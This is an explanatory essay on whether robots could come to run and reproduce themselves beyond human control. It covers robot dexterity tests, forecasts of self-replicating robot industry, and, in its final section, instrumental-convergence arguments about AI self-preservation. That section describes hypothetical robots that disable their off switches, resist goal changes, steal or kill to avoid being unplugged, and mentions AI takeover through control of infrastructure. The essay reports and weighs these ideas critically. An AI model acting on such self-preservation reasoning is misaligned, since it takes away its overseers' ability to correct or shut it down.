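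The model also makes espresso, folds boxes, peels vegetables and replaces a bin bag, about as well as models the company had trained specifically for each job. In one test, it folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although nobody had collected any folding data for those arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included*. When the company asked expert teleoperators with an average of 375 hours' practice to try the task on those arms for the first time, they succeeded about as often.

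New tasks are harder for robots than ones they have practised. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5% without guidance and 95% with it. The developers then used the coaching sessions to train the planning model, after which the robot could do the task without a coach. The robot can do some long jobs it has practised, such as taking out the rubbish, on a single command, but Exame reports that it cannot make toast from start to finish that way.

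Even the air fryer was not entirely new. The company searched the model's training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related material from a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data, they find it hard to say how novel a test instruction is.

These are a company's tests of its own product. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* points out that each robotics team chooses its own conditions and its own standard of success, so outsiders have had no common way to check the results. University laboratories have begun to address this with RoboArena, in which evaluators compare two models on the same type of arm without knowing which is which. This removes one source of bias, but it ranks models and does not measure how long a robot could work without help in someone's home.

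Promotional videos are even weaker evidence, because they can leave out failed attempts and the person at the controls. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, claims that whenever humanoid makers have shown their robots handling objects in front of a live audience, someone was controlling them remotely. Companies can also speed up footage to hide how slow a robot is. Physical Intelligence labels one of its customer videos as running at double speed, but not every company discloses this.

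### Robots at work

The robots now used in large numbers are mostly older types that do not run on general AI models. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, reports that China installed 295,045 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of world demand, which implies a world total of nearly 550,000. Factories worldwide had 177 robots for every 10,000 employees. Liu adds that robots that do run on such models remain largely in research, pilot projects or early sales.

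Most commercial estimates put the number of humanoid robots shipped in 2025 between 10,000 and 20,000, or about 2 to 4% of the number of industrial robots. Few of them do a job that someone would otherwise be paid for. Most humanoids are still learning, with teleoperators or in simulators, according to *Scientific American*. In December 2025, several executives of humanoid companies told the *Wall Street Journal* that the industry had oversold its products. The technology chief of Agility Robotics said his company was still working out how to build a humanoid that does useful work.

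General models are in limited commercial use on simpler machines. One of Physical Intelligence's customers uses them to pack orders and reports that each new version succeeds more often and is less tiring for its "remote intervention team". Such a team is needed because even a low failure rate means frequent interventions. A robot that handled 150 items an hour and failed with 5% of them would need help seven or eight times an hour. One person could look after several such robots, which would save the employer labour, but the robots would still need that person to keep working.

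Customers also can't simply turn on the newest models and let them run unattended. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets companies upload their own data to adapt the latest model to their robots and tasks. The company says deploying robots is "challenging" even with a capable model, because a business must also find a suitable use and build the right hardware.

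### Why Rodney Brooks expects slow progress

Experts disagree about how soon this will change. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips that robot developers use, said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved. Six months later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off.

Brooks led a robotics group at MIT, where he began building humanoids in 1992, and co-founded the company that developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also has a financial interest in the question, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. He complains that investors ask why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

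Brooks's main argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* concerns touch. He points out that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

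Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data has transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But he argues that people already knew how to capture and transmit the data for these systems, using telephones, cameras and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record a sensation of touch, store it and play it back. Tesla and Figure, two American companies developing humanoid robots, were planning in 2025 to teach them mainly from video. Brooks thinks video leaves out too much of what hands do.

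Readers of his essay raised good objections. A robotics researcher who signed himself Oliver was more impressed by how quickly the woman adapted. She had relied on touch all her life but found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. His own group has built soft robot hands that handle objects for long periods without any sensors, because the material gives way in the right places. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who has a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what a factory job requires.

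The match experiment shows that people normally depend on touch, but not that a machine must. Brooks gives a better example in his reply to the same reader. He can reach into an inside pocket of his bag, recognise several objects without seeing them and pull out the right one. More video from a robot's head would help little with that task.

His essay also cited 15 challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed for a humanoid "Olympics", all of which an eight-year-old can do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported that it had solved several of them by fine-tuning its latest model. By April 2026, robots running its general-purpose model π0.7 could make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt inside out and drive through a door, using only two-fingered grippers. These results don't refute the essay's claim about touch, because cameras can follow all of these tasks, but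 they suggest that robots can do more without touch than the essay implies.

Legs can also make humanoids dangerous to people nearby. A walking humanoid keeps its balance with powerful motors that make fast corrections, and if it falls, its limbs can be moving at high speed. Larger robots are more dangerous because one twice as large in every direction has eight times the mass, so moving it in the same way takes eight times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks. This danger is a serious obstacle to using humanoids as carers, but it matters less for robots on wheels or in factories without people.

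Brooks had not changed his mind by the summer of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he says nobody had yet demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He dismisses videos that seem to show otherwise as "humanoid theater", filmed on sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. The π0.7 trials in kitchens and bedrooms don't contradict him, since they tested whether a robot could follow instructions in an unfamiliar room, not whether it could climb a step or squeeze past a sofa.

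Brooks's other main example is Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. He counts three groups of people who support the cars: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who close doors that passengers left open. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much the cars relied on the remote staff. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

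Waymo's staff advise its cars rather than steer them, so a small team can support a large fleet. The cars are among the most independent robots on public roads, but some stopped when staff were too busy to answer their requests for help. The company has since changed its software so that the cars send fewer requests during a power cut. The need for people is shrinking, but for now even these cars need some human help.

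### How good is Brooks's record?

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them every year since. The table shows some of those related to robots and AI, with his own assessment of them as of mid-2026.

| Prediction | Date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Something new replaces deep learning as AI's "next big thing" | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
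| A chatbot with long-term context that avoids repetitive patterns is in use | 2025 | Fluent, but lacking long-term context; he calls himself too optimistic |
| A laboratory robot carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | No demonstration |
| A laboratory robot gets around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration |
| A large city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | 2027 to 2031 | No city has considered it, except perhaps Singapore |
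| A robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| Driverless taxis operate in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served 5 in 2025 and planned 10 for 2026 |

His record on robots is good, and when he has been wrong, he has usually been too optimistic. But most of these predictions are that something will not happen before a certain year, so someone who expected no progress at all would also have scored well on them. The predictions that something will happen by a certain year are a harder test, and he has done less well on those.

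Brooks also grades his own predictions, and some of the grades are generous. He uses large language models as an example of what came after deep learning, which is odd because they are a form of deep learning. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points in a large US city before 2032. He puts Waymo's service in a separate category, for things that people now regard as achieved although they differ from what was promised, because it uses remote staff. But for the 50-city prediction he now accepts taxis with remote helpers as driverless. By that standard, Waymo has arguably beaten his 2032 date by several years.

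In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This prediction will be hard to judge, because he has since explained that dexterity could improve markedly by then and still be pathetic, and he has not named a task that would test it.

### Is control the only thing missing?

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked), thinks the main obstacle for robots has been the lack of AI good enough to control them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control.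 This is the first step in his calculation of how fast an automated economy could grow.

Binder's best evidence is what machines have done with people at the controls. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also used machines to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but every motion had to be programmed in advance. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable. Binder reasons that if a person can do skilled work with such simple tools, an equally capable AI could too. Workplaces could also change to suit robots, for example by fixing a tool directly to the arm instead of building a hand to hold it.

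Some of the π0.7 results support him. The robot loaded the air fryer 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time with it, using the same arms and grippers. The guidance specified which step came next, and a more capable AI could do the same. Robots have also gone from sorting objects on a counter to folding laundry with much the same cameras and two-fingered grippers, so most of the recent progress must have come from software.

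Brooks would object that a simple gripper can do these jobs. He says nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industry, whereas Binder considers robot hands "already fairly good". The split hook is also a less clear-cut case than Binder suggests, because its wearer feels the cable pull against the shoulder and can use the rest of a human body to brace, lean and sense. And many remote jobs involve no physical contact, so an AI could be excellent at them without having learned how tightly to grip an object.

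Teleoperation could largely settle how much today's robots are limited by their hardware rather than by their AI. Experienced operators could spend a few months running them in ordinary homes, hospitals and building sites, using only the robots' cameras and other sensors. A sufficiently capable AI could do anything the operators managed with the same hardware, but better control would probably not be enough for tasks where they kept failing. In the shirt-folding test, a small version of this experiment, the operators did no better than π0.7, but they were using those arms for the first time and might have scored well above 80% with practice.

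Another useful test would compare two robots trained on the same tasks, one with video alone and the other with video and touch sensors. If the video-only robot did as well as the other at buttoning shirts and finding keys in a bag, Brooks's central argument would fail. If it stopped improving while the other kept getting better, collecting a million hours of video would look like a poor use of effort.

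The answer affects how to read AGI forecasts such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which cover only non-physical work. If Binder is right, capable robots could follow soon after AGI, as fast as factories could build them, but if Brooks is right, they could take years longer because someone would still have to invent the hands. An AI that could do all remote work would presumably help design those hands, but it would still need people or machines to build prototypes and test them until they wore out.

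## Could robots build and maintain more robots without people?

The second condition of the prediction is that machines can build, power and repair more machines without people. Even robots with excellent hands would depend on people if people still mined the copper for their motors, ran the power stations and made their chips. Those workers could stop the machines by refusing to work.

### What a robot industry would have to cover

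No single robot needs to be able to copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a set of factories whose machines make parts for other machines and can together reproduce the whole set. To run without people, it would have to cover at least:

- mining and smelting, from iron ore to small quantities of rare metals
- power stations, the grid and batteries
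- motors, gears, sensors and other robot parts
- chip plants, the machines inside them and the data centres that run the AI
- machine tools, and the construction of factories and roads
- transport between all of these, and repair

Some of the supply chains are long. Magnets that must work at high temperatures, for example, contain dysprosium, a metal that comes mainly from clay deposits in southern China and Myanmar. Binder describes this dependence in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind his essay on AGI and industry. A robot industry cut off from those deposits would have to find others or use weaker magnets.

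Robots would need repair even if their number never grew. In US accounts, equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value each year. If machinery wore out at 15% a year and nobody replaced it, less than half would be left after five years. Part of the recorded loss comes from obsolescence rather than wear, so real machines would last somewhat longer, but they would still wear out.

No country has an industry that meets all these needs without human labour. The published estimates are therefore of how fast such an industry could grow if one existed.

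### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once robots can build more robots and factories without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to begin after AI has taken over much cognitive work, partly because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. They also expect it to be slower than AI progress, partly because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

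In their first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI systems direct them. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold, which they get by multiplying three factors:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Average workers perform more like the best ones | about 2 times |
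| All firms run as well as the best firms | about 3 times |
| Office workers move into manual jobs | about 2 times |
| Together | 12 times, which they round to "about 10X" |

The tenfold figure is probably too high. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites US data in which a factory at the 90th percentile gets only about 50% more output than an average one from the same inputs. He attributes about a third of the difference between good and bad factories to things AI could improve, such as management. Much of the rest comes from differences in location and pricing, or from measurement error. Ten times the output would also take far more ore, electricity and machinery, however well AI directed the workers.

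In the second stage, robots replace the workers and begin to make more robots. The usual measure of speed is then the doubling time, or how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling worldwide took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that fully autonomous robots could at first double in about a year, given today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control them.

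One estimate compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Both figures appear as billions in the note.) If all of that added value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would reproduce itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better control by AI could make this two to four times faster, and that the gains from running day and night would outweigh the cost of the robots' labour. That brings the estimate to a year or less.

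The other is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour might then halve the cost of making a robot, which would lower the estimate to about a year.

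The first method leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories and would have to grow with them. The second values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and tentative, and its appendix ends with a slower estimate, "on the order of a few years". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses the return on investing in robots, and describes a doubling time of months as possible if factory construction does not cause delays.

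The third stage, which Davidson and Hadshar call nanotechnology, consists of very small machines that can build almost anything. Smaller things can generally copy themselves faster. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also cites duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that doubles in less than ten minutes.

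These organisms show that very fast copying is physically possible, but none of them can make steel or chips. Davidson and Hadshar concede that fruit flies may be too limited a model. They also project today's learning curves forward until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. This gives a doubling time anywhere between a few days and less than a second, a range so wide that it gives almost no information about speed. The prediction doesn't depend on this stage, because machines would no longer need human labour once ordinary factories could run and repair themselves.

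### Binder's calculation

Binder avoids the first weakness in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate by including the suppliers, and their suppliers in turn. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

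The newest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the full method, which uses the 398 for which the tables track both the industry and its main product. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each industry, Binder takes the materials and services it uses up per dollar of output.
2. He adds the buildings and equipment it needs, and how fast they wear out.
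3. He replaces all its workers with robots and computing. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock does the job of about four full-time employees. A $425,000 share of a data centre, built around one server with eight AI chips, supplies the thinking for about 130.
4. He finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest if they reinvested everything they made.

The last step comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that the economy can grow by a given factor in each round only if it produces at least that many times as much of every good as it uses. A shortage of electricity, for example, would limit growth even if steel were plentiful.

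An economy with a single good shows the logic more simply. Suppose that the good serves as raw material, machine and building. Its growth rate is then

g = s[(1 − a)/k − δ]

Here *a* is the amount of the good used up per unit of output, *k* the stock of machines and buildings needed per unit of yearly output, δ the share of that stock that wears out each year, and *s* the share of net output reinvested. The doubling time is (ln 2)/*g*.

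To illustrate with invented values rather than Binder's data, let a = 0.5, k = 0.6 and δ = 0.1. With everything reinvested (s = 1),

g = 0.5/0.6 − 0.1 ≈ 0.73 a year,

and output doubles in about 11 months. If people consume half of the net output (s = 0.5), it takes about 23 months. Binder's own results are similar, at roughly a year with full reinvestment and 20 months with half.

Under the same formula, an industry can maintain itself if (1 − a)/k equals δ, and it can grow if (1 − a)/k is larger. In the example, replacing worn-out machines would take only 12% of the output left after accounting for materials. If machines could do every job, they could therefore maintain themselves easily, even if Binder's growth rate were several times too high.

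Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment only replaces what has worn out.

The table shows Binder's growth rates, converted to doubling times in months. He adds the complications one at a time, so each row includes all those in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Actual operating hours | Around the clock, with maintenance breaks | No breaks at all |
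|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

"Roughly every year" is thus a fair summary of the doubling time only if factories run around the clock and people consume very little. With actual operating hours and ordinary levels of consumption, the same model gives a doubling time of three years. That is still far faster than today, when physical output takes decades to double.

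The cost of the robots hardly affects the result. If robot bodies were ten times as expensive and each worker needed ten times as much computing, an economy running around the clock would still double in about a year and a half, before accounting for mining costs, delays and consumption. Robots and data centres would make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy, while construction would rise from 5% to 20% and machinery from 1% to 17%. That economy is very different from the one the tables describe, and Leontief's success with steel is little evidence of how well the method works for such a large change.

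Binder ran a simpler version for 18 rich countries. He left out Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data looked distorted, and got doubling times from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 years in Germany. So the result isn't peculiar to American industry.

### Getting there from today's economy

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out how long the United States would need to reach that mix if it started once machines could do every job and did not let living standards fall.

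The first doubling is slow because the country makes too few machine tools and metals, and because power stations take a lot of capital to build. Binder uses electricity and other utilities as his best single measure of the economy's size. If factories run around the clock, half of output is reinvested and construction is delayed by half a year, their output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Without construction delays, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, about a thousand times the higher estimates of humanoid shipments for all of 2025.

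The model assumes that the whole economy follows the best possible investment plan. Real investors would make mistakes, compete for the same machine tools and perhaps wait to see whether the technology worked. Binder acknowledges that such an initial delay would add time, but points out that factories may already be much more automated when AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

People would remain essential during these years. Binder even expects more of them to work in factories for a while, as investors bid for labour to build the first automated plants.

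### Tasks that machines can't do

The calculation assumes both AGI and the full automation of physical work, and most disagreement with economists is about that premise. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of roughly 1% to US output over ten years. Goldman Sachs estimated a 7% gain in world output over a decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy that automates fully over 20 years and ends up growing by 18% a year, while the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth of 30% a year or more is possible by the end of the decade.

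*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes such gaps to different assumptions about how many tasks AI can take over, how much the remaining tasks hold it back and how fast firms adopt it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace labour in most or all tasks. Binder agrees that growth could be slow if full automation never happens, but calls that "a claim about technology rather than economics". Vasco Grilo, who shared an interview with Binder from Moorhouse (2026) in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, fairly judges that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

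Many economists doubt that AI can do much in large parts of the economy. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford researcher's opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues that AI will barely raise productivity in care, construction or hospitality. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US and British economies, so even doubling their productivity would raise total output by only about 20%. Binder replies that doctors, lawyers and babysitters are irrelevant to how fast factories can multiply, because he measures physical output rather than GDP. That answers the point about care and hospitality but not the one about construction. Construction is the largest industry in the fastest-growing economy he models, so his result would fail if robots could not put up buildings.

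*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) offers a numerical example of how far physical work could lag behind. Machines can do the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. The gap of 80 years follows from two assumptions, that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing and that available computing grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 22%, a year:

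ln(10⁷)/0.2 ≈ 81 years.

Davidson and Hadshar say that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles every two years. If computing doubled at that pace instead, the gap would shrink to about 47 years. The example also assumes that an hour of physical work takes almost 300 times as much computing as Binder's central figure for matching the human brain. Nobody knows the right number, so the example shows only that a long lag is possible.

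Binder's main reply is that people could do the tasks that are hard to automate. If machines took over 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers they replaced could all move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. By then, he expects, machines would probably be able to do that task too. The argument is sound if workers can switch easily, but weaker if the remaining task is maintaining chip-making equipment, which takes years to learn.

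It also addresses only the objection about growth. An industry that needed people for one task in 20 could grow very fast and still stop if those people refused to work. If machines are to take control from people and keep operating, the last few per cent of tasks matter as much as the rest.

### Chips and construction

Chip plants are among the hardest factories to build, and a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that they would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips account for too small a share of the required capital to hold back a mature robot economy, and that such an economy could make up for slow construction by building more plants. The reader doubted that money could make up for long lead times in such a complex industry. Binder conceded that he had not examined chips in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger category in his data.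 Another reader suggested that robots could use older kinds of chips, which are easier to make in large numbers.

The objection is stronger for the first years than for the mature economy. A plant that makes a small share of total output can still stop all production if nothing can replace its product, and an industry-wide average may not reveal the problem.

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder assumes that robots working around the clock could cut this to three to six months. If new buildings took two full years to become usable, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to about 17, according to his figures for an economy running around the clock.

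Delays matter more as growth speeds up. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder shows this with a simplified economy in which

g = A·e^(−gτ),

where *A* is the growth rate without delays and τ is the delay in years. To use invented values again, if A = 1.5 and τ = 0.5, growth is about 0.94 a year. Doubling *A* to 3 raises it only to about 1.45. Better production methods therefore help less and less, because concrete still has to harden and new chip plants still have to raise the share of chips that work.

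Binder nevertheless estimates in Part 3 that methods chosen to suit robots could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. For example, factories would no longer need offices and could return to techniques from 1947 that used more workers and fewer machines. These estimates leave out permitting time and the current years-long waiting lists for turbines and transformers. Binder excludes the waiting lists because they reflect queues rather than the time needed to build the equipment, but in the early years a factory owner would still have to wait. A listener to *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast with Davidson, said that tooling and supply chains have always been the bottleneck in manufacturing.

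### Energy and materials

Energy is a more serious limit than metals. Binder finds that the construction needed to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. He suggests running everything on electricity instead.

| Energy source, at projected 2030 costs | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|
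| Present mix, with no depletion | 11 |
| Nuclear | 17 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 18 |

These figures assume factories running around the clock and leave out construction delays and consumption. They are well above the 12 months that the earlier table gives after allowing for costlier mining and energy, so the table understates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. Binder also agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and added that batteries can be expensive. His essay's figure for a clean economy, a doubling time closer to two years than one, is more realistic than the headline figure.

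According to the Korea Times article, data centres could push up electricity prices and interest rates, and a crash in AI investments could slow the economy long before robots run it. Such a crash might delay an industrial explosion by years, but it would not change what automated factories could physically do.

Metals seem to be a smaller obstacle. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and Binder estimates that in an economy five times as large, mining a tonne of copper would take twice as much equipment. But mining is such a small part of production that needing more equipment to extract metals would reduce the growth rate only slightly, from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Aluminium, which is far more plentiful, could replace copper in most wiring. One reader worried about gold and silver, which electronics use in small amounts. In Binder's model, if mining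 iron, gold, silver and similar ores took 20 times as much capital, growth would slow noticeably, to 0.64 a year.

### How soon firms would use the machines

The economists Moll and Imas expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call economic growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% more reasonable, because the economy responds to new technology with long and variable delays. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and Binder gives no date for AGI, so their view and Binder's could both be right.

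Estimates of the delay differ widely. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that safety concerns could hold back the use of advanced AI for decades, a view that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes. Binder thinks the delay would be a few years, which he considers trivial when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet.

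That comparison fits software better than robots. A company can sign up for a chatbot in minutes, but replacing a factory's machinery takes money, space and usually a pause in production. A delay of a decade or two would also matter a great deal to anyone hoping to control the machines, even if the machines' eventual growth rate stayed the same.

### Who would decide what the machines build

Growth at Binder's maximum rate requires somebody to keep turning nearly all output into more factories. One reader of Part 1 wondered who would buy all the products, since people don't want a new car every other day. Others answered that the factories need no consumers, because governments could use the output for an arms race, and rulers could use it to remake the world according to their ideology or religion. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin raises a related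 doubt about today's AI boom. He says that AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely unaffected, in which case demand for computing would not grow fast enough to pay for the data centres.

In the one-sector formula, this choice is *s*, the share of output reinvested. People set *s* as long as they own and control the machines. They could choose a low value and use the rest of the output for houses and hospitals. Binder expects competition to push *s* up, because a country two years ahead in an economy that doubles every year would have four times its rival's production.

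Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that governments would stop listening to citizens whose taxes they no longer needed. He adds that governments would not need citizens as soldiers either, and compares the result to oil-rich states that already ignore their people. Humans would still rule such states, however.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure. Binder's tables can't show whether an AI would attempt this, because his calculated growth rate would be the same whether the factories obeyed an elected government, a dictator or an AI system that nobody could switch off.

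## Would autonomous machines have any reason to act against people?

Something would have to lead an AI system to resist people's attempts to switch it off before it could become impossible to switch off. People fear death and compete for rank because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and manufacturers don't build these instincts into robots. Yet every version of the prediction except gradual replacement normally requires machines that pursue goals against human wishes and continue when people object.

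### A robot with one task

The most influential argument for expecting conflict does not require machines to be malicious. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. He explained why in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors. It also has a reason to resist an owner who wants it to play checkers as well, because that would leave less time for chess. Nothing in its goal rules out theft or murder, so Omohundro expects it to break into computers, rob banks and kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, unless its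 design counteracts these tendencies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into two general claims. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. His instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different machines would pursue them. These include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file them.

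The argument has four premises:

1. The machine has a goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
2. Its picture of the world includes itself, the people around it and the fact that they can stop it.
3. It is more likely to reach its goal if it stays in operation, has more resources and avoids interference.
4. Nothing else in its goals or its controls outweighs these advantages.

If all four are true, the machine will act to secure these advantages even when people object.

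Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the cup and 0 for anything else, and there is a probability *p* that someone will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the switch first without losing any reward, its expected reward is 1. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is one in a million.

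*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 online exchange in which Russell gave other researchers a harsher version of the argument. He described a robot that can press a button to switch off the human. He wrote that the robot will press it even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and called this "a simple mathematical observation". The mathematics is correct, but it describes a robot that has exactly the goal Russell gives it and always finds the best plan.

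Many machines don't meet the second premise. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that a program's goals have no meaning outside the set of possibilities it searches. An ordinary chess program compares chess moves. Pulling out the plug is not a chess move, so its search can't include it, however well it plays. This is a good reason not to fear chess programs or factory arms that repeat a fixed sequence, but it is less reassuring about robots that run on models trained on the internet. Google's RT-2 could pick out Taylor Swift although no robot recording had shown her, and a similar model could recognise an off switch too.

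The third premise is weaker than it looks. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that Bostrom is humble about a machine's ends but not about the means it would choose. Gallow uses decision theory to work out what a superintelligent agent with unknown desires would tend to choose, treating those desires as random. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that leave more options open later.

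A simple example shows where the last tendency comes from. Suppose that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, that staying on lets it choose among nine others, and that its preferences among all ten are random. Nine out of ten such machines would then need to stay on to get the outcome they prefer most. But Gallow finds no similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. Real machines also won't have random goals, because people train them to be useful.

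Bostrom himself allows for exceptions. A machine that can't gather resources easily, or that faces equally powerful rivals, may have little reason to gather more. Software that can move to another body need not protect any particular one, and would have more reason to protect its goals. A household robot whose software could restart in a replacement would lose only a few minutes if someone smashed it.

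### Goals that nobody chose

A careful engineer might avoid the mistake of designing a robot that cares only about coffee. But engineers train modern AI systems by reinforcing certain behaviour rather than writing their goals line by line, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour.

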